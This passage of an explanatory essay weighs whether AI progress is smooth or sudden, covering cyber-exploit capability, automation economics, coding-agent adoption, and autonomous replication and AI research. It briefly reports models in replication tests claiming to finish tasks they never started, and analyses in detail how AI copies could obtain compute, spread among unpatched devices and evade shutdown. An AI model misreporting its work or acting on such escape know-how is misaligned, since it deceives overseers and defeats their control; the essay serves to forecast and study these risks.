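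Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding the flaw is a separate skill. In Anthropic's tests on real software, earlier models could rarely use a flaw to take control of a program, while Mythos Preview often could.

An attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in half of the programs it examines but can exploit only 2% of the flaws it finds. It succeeds against 1% of programs. If the share of flaws it can exploit rises to 40%, it succeeds against 20% of programs, even though it is no better at finding flaws. Exploit development is the last bottleneck here, and Google DeepMind's argument for smooth progress is weakest in such cases.

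### Did Mythos Preview find more flaws, or did people search harder?

Anthropic's partners used the model through Project Glasswing, a program to secure important software. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits for the program. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 major organizations soon rose above its 2025 baseline, by 142% in April and 262% in May.

The number of flaws found depends on the amount of searching as well as on the searcher's skill, so the rise does not show that Mythos Preview was several times better at finding them. The partners would have produced the same rise with a model no better than the last if they had searched 3.6 times as much and each search had been as productive as before. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better the model is on a fixed budget. The timing of the rise is also imprecise, because public records lag behind discovery.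 A fair test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget.

The companies' own accounts are favorable but don't settle the question. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of its security testing in less than three weeks, but this doesn't show how Mythos Preview compares with its predecessors. According to the startup AISLE, small open models can also spot several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognizing a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so this result may understate the gap between those models and Mythos Preview.

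Curl, a widely used code library, allows a closer comparison with earlier tools. Security experts had examined its code very thoroughly, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that turned out not to be real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that AI was already very good at finding flaws. However, curl may have had few flaws left for even a far better model to find.

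Mythos Preview probably made more difference by helping people decide which reports to take seriously. Cloudflare noted that it raised few false alarms, and curl's maintainers agreed. A model that can build a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Suppose a maintainer needs an hour to assess each report. If one report in five is real, confirming a flaw takes five hours on average. If four in five are real, it takes an hour and a quarter, so the maintainer can deal with four times as many real flaws in the same time, even if the model is no better at finding them.

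### A lead of months and a large response

Mythos Preview's general lead was one or two months when measured against all developers' models. Yet Anthropic withheld it from the public, which its safety policy did not require, and paid for much of a large effort to fix other companies' software. Anthropic also held a 24-hour safety review before allowing staff to use an early version widely, which it had not done for any previous model.

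That response makes sense if the danger depends on particular skills. An average over hundreds of tests can move by a few months' progress while a model goes from usually failing at one skill to often succeeding. Epoch AI thinks that general access to Mythos Preview would probably have forced software makers to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The public release of GPT-5.5 led to no catastrophe, but GPT-5.5 was much weaker at developing exploits than the finished Mythos Preview, so its release is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been generally available.

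Anthropic has since restricted access to the dangerous skill separately from the rest of the model. Each Fable model is the corresponding Mythos model with extra safeguards. Fable 5.1 detects security-related requests and passes most of them to the older Opus 4.8, so it performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on security tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organizations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2.

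Delaying access also gives defenders time, though not much. On Epoch AI's trend, an ordinary model would reach Mythos Preview's level of security skill in November 2026, about seven months after April. If other developers then offered such a model without similar safeguards, any flaws that software makers had not yet fixed would be exposed.

### Is ten years the right standard?

Mythos Preview's lead falls short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" jump. Even the top of the range for its lead in security, 13 months, is about a ninth of that.

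It is hard to imagine any AI model meeting this standard. Ten years of progress on the AECI would be 136 points, nearly five times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to Mythos Preview. METR's time horizon recently doubled every 3.6 months, so ten years would be 33 doublings, and a successor to Opus 4.6 would need to handle tasks that take a person millions of years.

The standard still suits AI Impacts' question of whether a single advance can put its inventor a decade ahead of everyone else. Mythos Preview did not give its developer such a lead. By mid-August, the industry's best ECI score was slightly below the trend in that score.

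People who have to prepare for new capabilities need a different cutoff, one that depends on how quickly they can respond. AI Impacts' method of measuring jumps in units of time works well for this. An electric utility that takes five years to build a power line can ignore a model that arrives seven months early. But a software company that needs six months to repair its products, and had planned to finish just before such models appeared, would be exposed a month before it started the repairs.

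## Automating work one task at a time

Most jobs combine many tasks, and AI usually takes over only some of them at first. Even if the share of tasks that AI can do rises steadily, output may not, because people still have to do the rest at their old pace.

Suppose that a fraction a of the work on a project becomes instant and free, while the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes 1 − a years, so its speed rises by a factor of

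1/(1 − a).

Automating 50% of a project's work makes the project twice as fast, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. If AI takes over another tenth of the original work every year, the project speeds up by 11% in the first year and by 100% in the ninth. The neutron count in Fermi's pile follows the same formula, with k in place of a.

But progress on the last tasks may be slower. If AI automates half of the remaining work each year, a goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, and speed doubles each year. The early years look similar in both cases, so a forecaster can't learn much from them about how quickly the last tasks will be automated.

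### From spending to tasks: Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is the most detailed attempt to derive the speed of this process from its inputs. Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable for employers, and that they could adapt their work within a year if they made it a priority. His model has three main steps.

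1. Spending on the largest training run, multiplied by compute per dollar and by the efficiency of the algorithms, gives effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI would need 10³² operations of training to do 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ to do all of them.
3. AI then raises output, including the output of chip and software research, and effective compute grows faster.

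The second step's gap of four orders of magnitude is very uncertain. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests it is five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain sizes and IQ scores suggests about two orders of magnitude. Davidson considered anything from one to eight plausible.

Davidson first calculated how fast human investment alone would close the gap. Effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers gave their largest training runs a rising share of the world's chips, then by about 0.4 once that share stopped rising. At these rates, the transition would take about eight years. A more detailed version with further bottlenecks gave 12 years without help from AI and five with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn assumptions.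 The median transition took 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Most of the economic change comes late in these simulations. The median doubling time of world output is 8.4 years five years before full automation, 2.4 years two years before, and 0.7 years one year before. Davidson thinks these doubling times are too short, because his model has no delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work. Such delays could also determine whether the economy passes Christiano's output-doubling test.

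The result depends most on how much compute it takes to train AI that can do everything, and second most on the size of the gap. When Davidson lowered the median requirement by five orders of magnitude, the median transition shortened to 1.7 years. If the final requirement stays the same, a wider gap makes the transition longer but full automation arrives sooner, because moderately capable AI appears earlier and helps with the remaining research.

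Davidson assumes that capability improves continuously with effective compute, so his model can't test premise 3. The model does show how fast the transition could be even if the premise is true. He separately estimated about a 6% chance that AI progress would jump by more than ten years' worth around the human level.

### How Davidson's inputs have fared

Davidson expected investment to speed up once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. Astral Codex Ten reports that his model put this "wake-up" around 2034. The blog said that within months of Davidson's report this date already looked far too late, because the rush for AI chips had begun.

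Davidson's assumptions about technology were cautious too. He assumed that compute per dollar would at first double about every three years, or grow 1.26-fold a year, while Epoch AI now measures 1.49-fold. He assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two and a half years, or improve about 1.3-fold a year, although most measurements at the time suggested a doubling time of one to two years. Recent estimates are about threefold a year or higher. A 2025 review by John Crox, described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), found that Davidson had underestimated the growth of effective compute.

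Even by the lowest of these estimates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. If developers could sustain that rate, they would cross Davidson's gap in 3.4 years instead of eight, without any help from AI.

When Davidson wrote his report, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year for four years, it would reach about 10²⁹, still only a thousandth of his best guess for what AI needs to do 20% of tasks. Nobody has measured what share of tasks AI can readily do today. If it is already close to 20%, Davidson's requirements were far too high, and his model would predict a faster transition with lower ones.

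### The economists' weak links

Many economists expect a much slower change. The economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is far less than 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year over that period. As computing became almost free, people spent their time on the tasks computers couldn't do.

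Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model output Y as a combination of tasks Yᵢ:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is a potential "weak link", and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

Suppose that the tasks accounting for a share s of costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the terms for those tasks fall to zero. The other terms made up a share 1 − s of the sum, so output rises by a factor of

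(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With σ = 1/2, making all software infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive labor, which they take to be a third of GDP. Automating it perfectly would raise GDP by a little under 20% with σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. It would raise GDP by 50% with σ = 1/2 and more than triple it with σ = 3/4.

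These figures assume that the displaced workers do nothing else. If they instead spread evenly over the remaining tasks, and people do all of those tasks, each task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labor. The exponent then rises by one, to 1/(1 − σ). With σ = 2/3, this gives 1/(1 − s)³, which is Davidson's upper limit for the gain from unlimited AI labor. With σ = 0, it gives 1/(1 − s), the simple formula from the start of this section.

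| Share automated | Workers move, σ = 0 (simple formula) | Workers don't move, σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Workers move, σ = 2/3 (Davidson's upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.1× | 1.95× |
| 50% | 2× | 1.3× | 8× |
| 90% | 10× | 2.7× | 1,000× |
| 99% | 100× | 7.2× | 1,000,000× |

The difference between the columns would be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic growth at 20%, but at 90% it would separate a richer economy from an unrecognizable one. The outcome depends heavily on both σ and workers' ability to change jobs. In Jones and Tonetti's example, if the displaced cognitive workers doubled the labor available for the remaining human tasks, GDP would rise by about 48% instead of just under 20%. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, therefore includes two extremes, one in which workers move freely and one in which each worker can do only a single task.

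Jones and Tonetti's fuller model lets workers move and lets automation speed up research. They fitted it to American history, using ChatGPT to estimate when each task had become automated, which they call a "heroic measurement." They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth through 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little, because the remaining tasks would have limited output.

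If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13% above the existing trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, annual growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. Even in this faster scenario, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

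The researchers also compared a case in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep 3% of tasks. Under the historical pattern, the two cases look the same for 75 years, so nobody could tell from decades of smooth economic data which path the economy was on, although one ends in explosive growth and the other in stagnation.

Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario of a later version of the paper. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks AI will take over the remaining tasks much earlier. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a slower case, in which people's share of tasks shrinks only as a power law in time. If that share fell in proportion to 1/t, output would rise in a straight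 line under the simple formula.

People seem to disagree mainly about the last few tasks, and history offers little guidance because no earlier technology came close to doing every task. Weak links also limit AI's benefits more than they limit its harms. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. An attacker could use AI that is very good at hacking to disable a bank, even if the same AI couldn't run one.

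### Can people and machines share a job?

AI Impacts considers two reasons AI might become much more valuable when it reaches human level. One is a "human-competition threshold." An AI system slightly worse than a person might have no buyers, while a slightly better one might replace people everywhere.

AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, so the system would overtake them at different times. Even compared with one person, it would be better at some tasks and worse at others. A threshold could still exist if an employer had to choose between the person and the system for the whole job.

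The other argument starts from AI's uneven skills. A system can replace a person only once it is adequate at everything the job requires, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts of the job. For instance, a self-driving car might notice bicycles much better than human drivers do long before it is safe enough to drive alone. Bicycle safety could improve suddenly once self-driving cars became common.

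But people can usually benefit from a machine's strengths before it can replace them. Drivers already let computers navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. AI Impacts admits that this doesn't work for every skill. If a computer is very fast but can't steer safely, a human driver can't use its speed.

The reply is convincing when a job is easy to divide. Dividing it adds work, though, since someone has to hand over the tasks and check the results. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a 2026 paper on AI automation, shows why the order of the tasks matters. A person can check several consecutive AI steps once, at the end, but has to check each one separately if human steps come between them. An improvement that lets AI do one more step can therefore join two chains of AI steps, and the employer may then reorganize the whole process.

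The paper's data on real work fit this account. The steps AI does tend to be next to each other, and when the steps it could do are scattered, it does fewer of them.

### Why a firm may automate several tasks at once

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which one badly done task spoils the result, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In their model, output is the product of the quality of every task, and a worker with fewer tasks can spend longer on each and do it better. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that automating a task can therefore raise output even when the machine does it slightly worse than the worker did.

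Take a job with n tasks, and let the worker's original quality on each be 1. If machines of quality θ take over k of them, and quality is proportional to the time spent, output becomes

θᵏ × (n/(n − k))^(n−k).

Suppose n is 4, θ is 1, and renting a machine for one task costs 1.45 times the value of the worker's original output.

| Tasks automated | Output | Rent | Output minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
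| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.37 | 1.45 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.90 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.35 | −0.35 |

The firm loses money if it automates one task but makes money if it automates two, because the worker's extra time is worth more when machines do more of the job. If the machines' quality were 0.98, automating two tasks would leave 0.94 after rent, so the firm would automate nothing. With a 2% improvement in the machines, the firm goes from automating nothing to automating half the job, and output roughly quadruples.

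The firm's profit does not jump, though. A profit-maximizing firm switches as soon as the two options are equally profitable, so the extra output at that point only pays for the machines. Jones and Tonetti similarly argue that, across the whole economy, switching a task to machines brings no gain at first, and that the gain comes later as the machines keep improving.

The last task can be harder to automate than the earlier ones. In the example, a worker with only one task left does it four times as well as before, so a machine of quality 1 would ruin the output, even though it matches the worker's original standard. The worker may therefore become more valuable for years and then lose the whole job.

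Employers' incentives have the same effect. Imas imagines that automating a task costs $10 million. An employer has far more reason to pay this if the task is the worker's only remaining one than if the worker has 19 others, because automating the last task saves a whole salary. A reader of his article inferred that a job would disappear very abruptly once other firms' progress had left only one of its tasks to automate. Imas expects jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, to be at greater risk than consulting, even though AI already does more of the work in consulting.

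The cost of reliability may delay that last step. Li and colleagues (2026) find that good performance can be cheap while near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so full automation often isn't the cheapest option. Firms would also switch at different times, so their total output could rise smoothly even if each one reorganized overnight, just as an average over many skills can hide sudden gains in each.

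### How coding agents spread

Programming provides the best evidence on whether real use of AI rose steadily or jumped, because developers leave public records on GitHub, a site where they store and share code. Coding agents became a distinct kind of tool only in the first half of 2025. A JetBrains (2026) survey of more than 15,000 developers found that between May and July 2026, 90% of professional developers used these agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily.

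The share of projects using agents rose less dramatically. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of agents in 129,134 GitHub projects and estimated that 16% to 23% had adopted them. An updated version puts the figure at 22% to 29% on February 21, 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Very Much*, reports that a follow-up study found more than twice as much adoption in newly created projects. The models of bundled automation would predict this, since a new project has no established routine to reorganize. All of these figures are probably too low, because 41% of projects with configuration files for agents had no sign of agents in their commits, the recorded changes to the code.

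The clearest jump came in code review. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (2026) finds that AI's share of reviews rose from roughly 20% to 40% within weeks of the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, then reached about two thirds roughly a year later. In log-odds, the first rise was almost as large as the second. Better models are a plausible cause of the jump, but we can't distinguish their effect from that of new review products by timing alone.

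Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also grew very fast. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that Claude Code's public commits rose from 180,000 in the week of September 29, 2025, to 2.6 million in the week of March 16, 2026, doubling about every six weeks on average. Their share of the total rose from 0.7% to 4.5%. Opus 4.5, the model that You and Bye associate with a critical threshold, came out between those dates, but two data points can't show whether growth sped up when it came out.

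More recent data do not show another jump. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, found visible signs of them in 21% of 600 recent public pull requests (proposed changes to code) in its August 2026 edition, and in 21% of 1,805 in its November edition. The first sample is too small to rule out a change of a few percentage points, and many agents leave no visible sign, but a doubling would have shown up.

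Coding agents spread quickly once they worked well enough, with at least one sharp jump, but different measures of their use rose at different times. Most developers were already using agents when only about a fifth of public code changes showed visible signs of them. Use varies even among heavy users. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

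That does not make Anthropic's programmers ten times as productive, because a in the formula is a share of working time, not of code. Suppose programmers spend 30% of their time writing code and 30% reviewing it. If AI takes over 90% of the writing, and using it takes them no time, they work 1.37 times as fast. If it also takes over 90% of the reviewing, they work 2.2 times as fast. The second step saves as many hours as the first but adds more than twice as much speed.

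## Autonomous replication as a threshold

An AI system can replicate autonomously if it can obtain money and computing power, run copies of itself and keep them running without human help, and if the copies can do the same. When AI does most of a job, a person can usually do the rest. A system that had to support itself would have no such help, so one missing skill could stop it.

AI safety researchers often treat autonomous replication as a qualitative threshold. Once copies of an AI can start further copies, their number depends on how well they survive and no longer on how many copies people want. Safety experts also worry that developers could not easily find or shut down copies running in places they don't know about, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

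### How many copies each copy makes

Let R be the average number of further copies that each copy establishes before someone shuts it down or it runs out of money. Suppose that 100 copies escape. If R is 0.9, they establish 90 more, which establish 81, and so on. There are about 1,000 in all, counting the first 100, and then none. If R is 1.1, there are about 260 copies in the tenth generation, and the number keeps growing. For R below 1, the total over all generations is

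100/(1 − R),

which is the formula for the neutrons in a reactor that is not yet critical.

R can rise smoothly with capability, as premise 3 requires, even though its consequences change completely near 1. Raising R from 0.9 to 1.1 takes a 22% increase, which one ordinary new model might bring.

Growth just above the threshold can be slow, though. At R = 1.1, the population takes about seven generations to double. That is a week if a copy needs a day to establish its successors, and seven months if it needs a month. Luck also matters while there are few copies. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the chance q that a single copy's line eventually dies out is the smallest solution of

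q = e^(R(q − 1)).

At R = 1.1, q is 82%, so most lines started by a single escaped copy would die out. At R = 2, q is 20%. With 100 independent copies, at least one line would almost certainly survive in either case.

R depends on the number of attempts as well as their success rate. If a copy makes m attempts to establish another one during its lifetime, and each works with probability s, then R = ms. A copy that makes 20 attempts reaches R = 1 with a success rate of 5%, and one that makes 200 attempts needs only 0.5%. A system could fail nearly every time and still multiply, as long as each attempt takes few resources and a failure doesn't get it shut down.

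### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the skills a system would need to replicate autonomously. The system would have to do four things: obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtain money or computing power, install itself on new computers, and keep its access to them for long periods. The institute divided these into 20 families of tasks, which models attempted in an isolated environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

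The institute tested seven frontier models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. Each model had ten attempts, and one success was enough. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. This measure is reasonable for a system that can keep trying, but too generous for any stage where a single mistake would end the run.

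Models did well on tasks with a clearly defined procedure, such as ordering computing power from a cloud provider. They had more trouble setting up copies that would keep running, and every model failed a simulated identity check like those financial companies use. The institute expected later models to do substantially better on that check. Some failures may have had little to do with skill, since models sometimes reported finishing tasks they had never started, or refused to continue after detecting that the environment was simulated.

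### A rising average and a missing step

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 task families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. In log-odds, the success rate rose by at least 1.4 a year on average, about as fast as the gentle curve in the earlier worked example. The average score could therefore have risen this quickly without a leap.

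The gains were uneven. Models were best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, but still struggled to install copies and maintain access. Replication requires every stage to work. The scores below are invented, and the last column assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently.

| | Obtain weights | Obtain resources | Install copies | Keep access | Average | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
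| Equal skills | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 24% |
| One skill missing | 95% | 95% | 90% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Missing skill partly acquired | 95% | 95% | 90% | 40% | 80% | 32% |

Between the last two rows, the average rises by ten points, which is no more than a typical year's improvement, but the system goes from never completing the sequence to completing it about a third of the time. All-or-nothing scoring produces the same effect.

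The institute infers that a model probably can't replicate by itself if it can't do all the RepliBench tasks. It doesn't infer that a model that can do them all can replicate, because the model might still fail to combine them, or might fail in real conditions, which are harder than the simplified tests.

### Tests of the whole sequence

In later experiments, models had to combine the steps. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one in his newsletter. An agent found weaknesses in its test environment about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time, and then copied itself about 88% of the time with the help of ready-made tools. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%. Raising the copying rate to 100% would increase this only to 42%, while raising the exploitation rate, the lowest of the three, from 53% to 80% would increase it to 56%.

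*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a test computer and installed a working AI system there in 81% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33%. Both installed an open Qwen model rather than themselves, because Qwen's weights were the ones they had. When Qwen models tried to install themselves, one with 27 billion parameters succeeded up to 33% of the time and one with 122 billion succeeded 6% to 19% of the time. A chain started by Opus 4.6 would therefore continue at Qwen's success rate, and R depends on the later generations. At 33%, each copy would need just over three attempts to produce one new copy on average (R = 1), provided it could always find targets as weak as those in the test, and real targets would often be harder.

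Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines small models, which can run outside data centers. It reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps of self-replication but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the sequence, reaching all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

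Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed." As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers used their own software to launch the models and told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are good reasons not to estimate a real-world R from the result. They don't undermine the comparison between models, since small models failed under the same easy conditions, and the forecast is about when they will start to succeed.

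The tests also measure what models can do when told to. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

Developers' own security tests show a similar gap between completing individual steps and completing the whole task. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 says that two versions of the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. This is evidence about one way a system could get new computers, which is to break into them, and a system that paid for its computing power would not need to do that.

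METR considered replication more directly when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025. It concluded that further incremental development of such models was unlikely to create a risk of "rogue replication," its term for replication outside human control. The model had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. Public models now reach 27 hours, although on different tasks, so METR's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them.

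### What a large population would need

A system can meet the definition of autonomous replication and still be unable to support a large population of copies, because every copy needs hardware. Nolan puts some frontier models at more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would fill the memory of about 63 H100 chips. If 100,000 copies each needed their own set, they would occupy over 6 million H100s. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's chip count and share of global AI compute, that is roughly 40% to 55% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Copies could use fewer chips by sharing them, since one set can handle many tasks at once, but sharing would also make the copies easier to shut down together.

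Cybersecurity experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights through a company's network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them considered self-replication infeasible for now for anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos.

Small models need far less hardware. A model with 26 billion parameters fits on one H100, so 100,000 copies would use less than 1% of the same world total. They might not even need AI chips. Anthropic's researchers split a model of that size across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran, though slowly. Hardware is therefore a severe constraint on the large models that are most likely to have the necessary skills. It is only a mild constraint on small models, which still lack some of those skills, so it will matter less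 as they improve.

Money also limits copies that rent their hardware. Suppose a copy costs $50 a day to run and setting up another costs $500. A copy that earns $49 a day eventually goes broke. One that earns $55 can pay for a successor every 100 days, and one that earns $100 can do so every ten days. A small increase in daily earnings, from $49 to $55, can therefore turn a shrinking population into a growing one.

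In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a speculative scenario, self-replicating systems emerge in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 instances by November. Starting from a single copy, that growth would take 16.6 doublings, or about one every nine days. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to double in days, so the scenario's growth rate is not excessive. Its starting date looks too early, since Zhou and Freeman still described such replicators as a future possibility in October.

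### Why there may be no clear line

No capability score corresponds to R = 1, because R depends on the model's environment as well as the model. Better security, stricter identity checks or more expensive chips would lower R for the same model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly separates the environment, the source of the threat and the model's capability when analyzing replication risk.

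R also changes as the population grows. Copies compete with each other for cheap chips, vulnerable devices and paid work, and a larger population gives defenders more reason to act. A simple way to represent this is

R(N) = R₀(1 − N/K),

where N is the number of copies, R₀ is the value of R when there are very few, and K is the number at which no new copy could find a place. Growth stops when R(N) falls to 1, which happens at N = K(1 − 1/R₀). If K is a million, the population levels off at about 10,000 for an R₀ of 1.01, at 91,000 for 1.1 and at 500,000 for 2. On these assumptions, a system that barely passes the threshold produces a small, persistent nuisance, and the nuisance gets larger as the system improves.

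Human help also makes the threshold harder to define. A model that can't pass an identity check could work with a person who can. With such help, a population of model copies might grow long before any model could replicate entirely by itself.

### Why it may still be sharp

R is a product of several factors, so modest improvements in each compound. If a new model makes 10% more attempts, finds suitable computers 10% more often, installs itself 10% more reliably, survives 10% longer and runs on hardware that is 10% cheaper, R could rise by as much as 61%, from 0.7 to 1.13. Someone tracking only one of these factors would see a 10% improvement.

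Copies may also improve after they escape. When small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If nothing else changed, an increase that large would nearly double R, for example from 0.6 to 1.1. A population that looked certain to die out could then start to grow without a new model or any change in the outside world.

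An average R over all computers can also mislead. R might be far below 1 on well-run company networks and above 1 among household devices that nobody updates. Copies that spread mostly among those household devices would multiply even if the average were below 1.

The speed of the response also matters. Zhou and Freeman call a doubling time of days slow, but a population that doubled every three days would grow about 25-fold in two weeks and a million-fold in two months. Defenders can push R back below 1 by repairing the devices or cutting off the money. They would have to do this in many places, because there would be no central point to switch off. The longer they took, the more copies they would have to remove.

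Researchers could get some warning by measuring R in sealed networks. They could plot 1 − R, the inverse of the total number of copies per original copy, as Fermi did with neutrons. But Fermi measured the pile he was going to run, whereas researchers would be measuring R only for the sealed network. A forecaster would still have to guess how much easier or harder replication is on computers outside it.

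## AI that does research independently

AI research may have a threshold like the one for self-copying AI, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Even if AI's research skill rose steadily, the pace of progress could change suddenly once this feedback loop became self-sustaining.

AI can take part in research at three levels. It can help researchers, who still choose the questions and check the results. It can replace some of them by taking on whole projects, as a junior colleague would. Or it can run the research without people, deciding what to study and when a question is settled. At the first two levels, the work people still do limits the pace of research.

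AI could go abruptly from helping researchers to replacing them, because someone has to check its work. Suppose a project takes a researcher 20 days, and checking an AI's attempt at it takes one day. If 2% of attempts are good, each good result takes an average of 50 days of checking, so the researcher is better off working alone. At 5%, it takes 20 days, the same as working alone. At 20%, it takes five. On the gentle curve in the earlier worked example, the success rate would rise from 5% to 20% in about 13 months, after years in which delegating a project would have taken longer than doing it.

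### Productivity and progress

Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, the model that was ahead of the trend in April 2026. On average, they estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. However quickly researchers write code, they need compute to test promising ideas at scale, and discoveries tend to get harder to make.

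Other measures of output also exaggerate progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but had increased it less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of that work were only 1.4- to 2-fold.

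Mythos Preview was not yet replacing researchers. In a separate Anthropic survey of 18 staff members, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. The survey is weak evidence because it is so small. A month later, METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its size and framing, and noted that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

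Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task whose solution depended on five key insights. It rediscovered four, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the task gave quick, clear feedback, which much research does not. Mythos Preview missed the fifth insight partly because it ran short of time and partly because it judged its ideas poorly and tested them too little.

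### Research without a ready-made score

Two later experiments tested whether AI could carry out a project from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to have models invent a new post-training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

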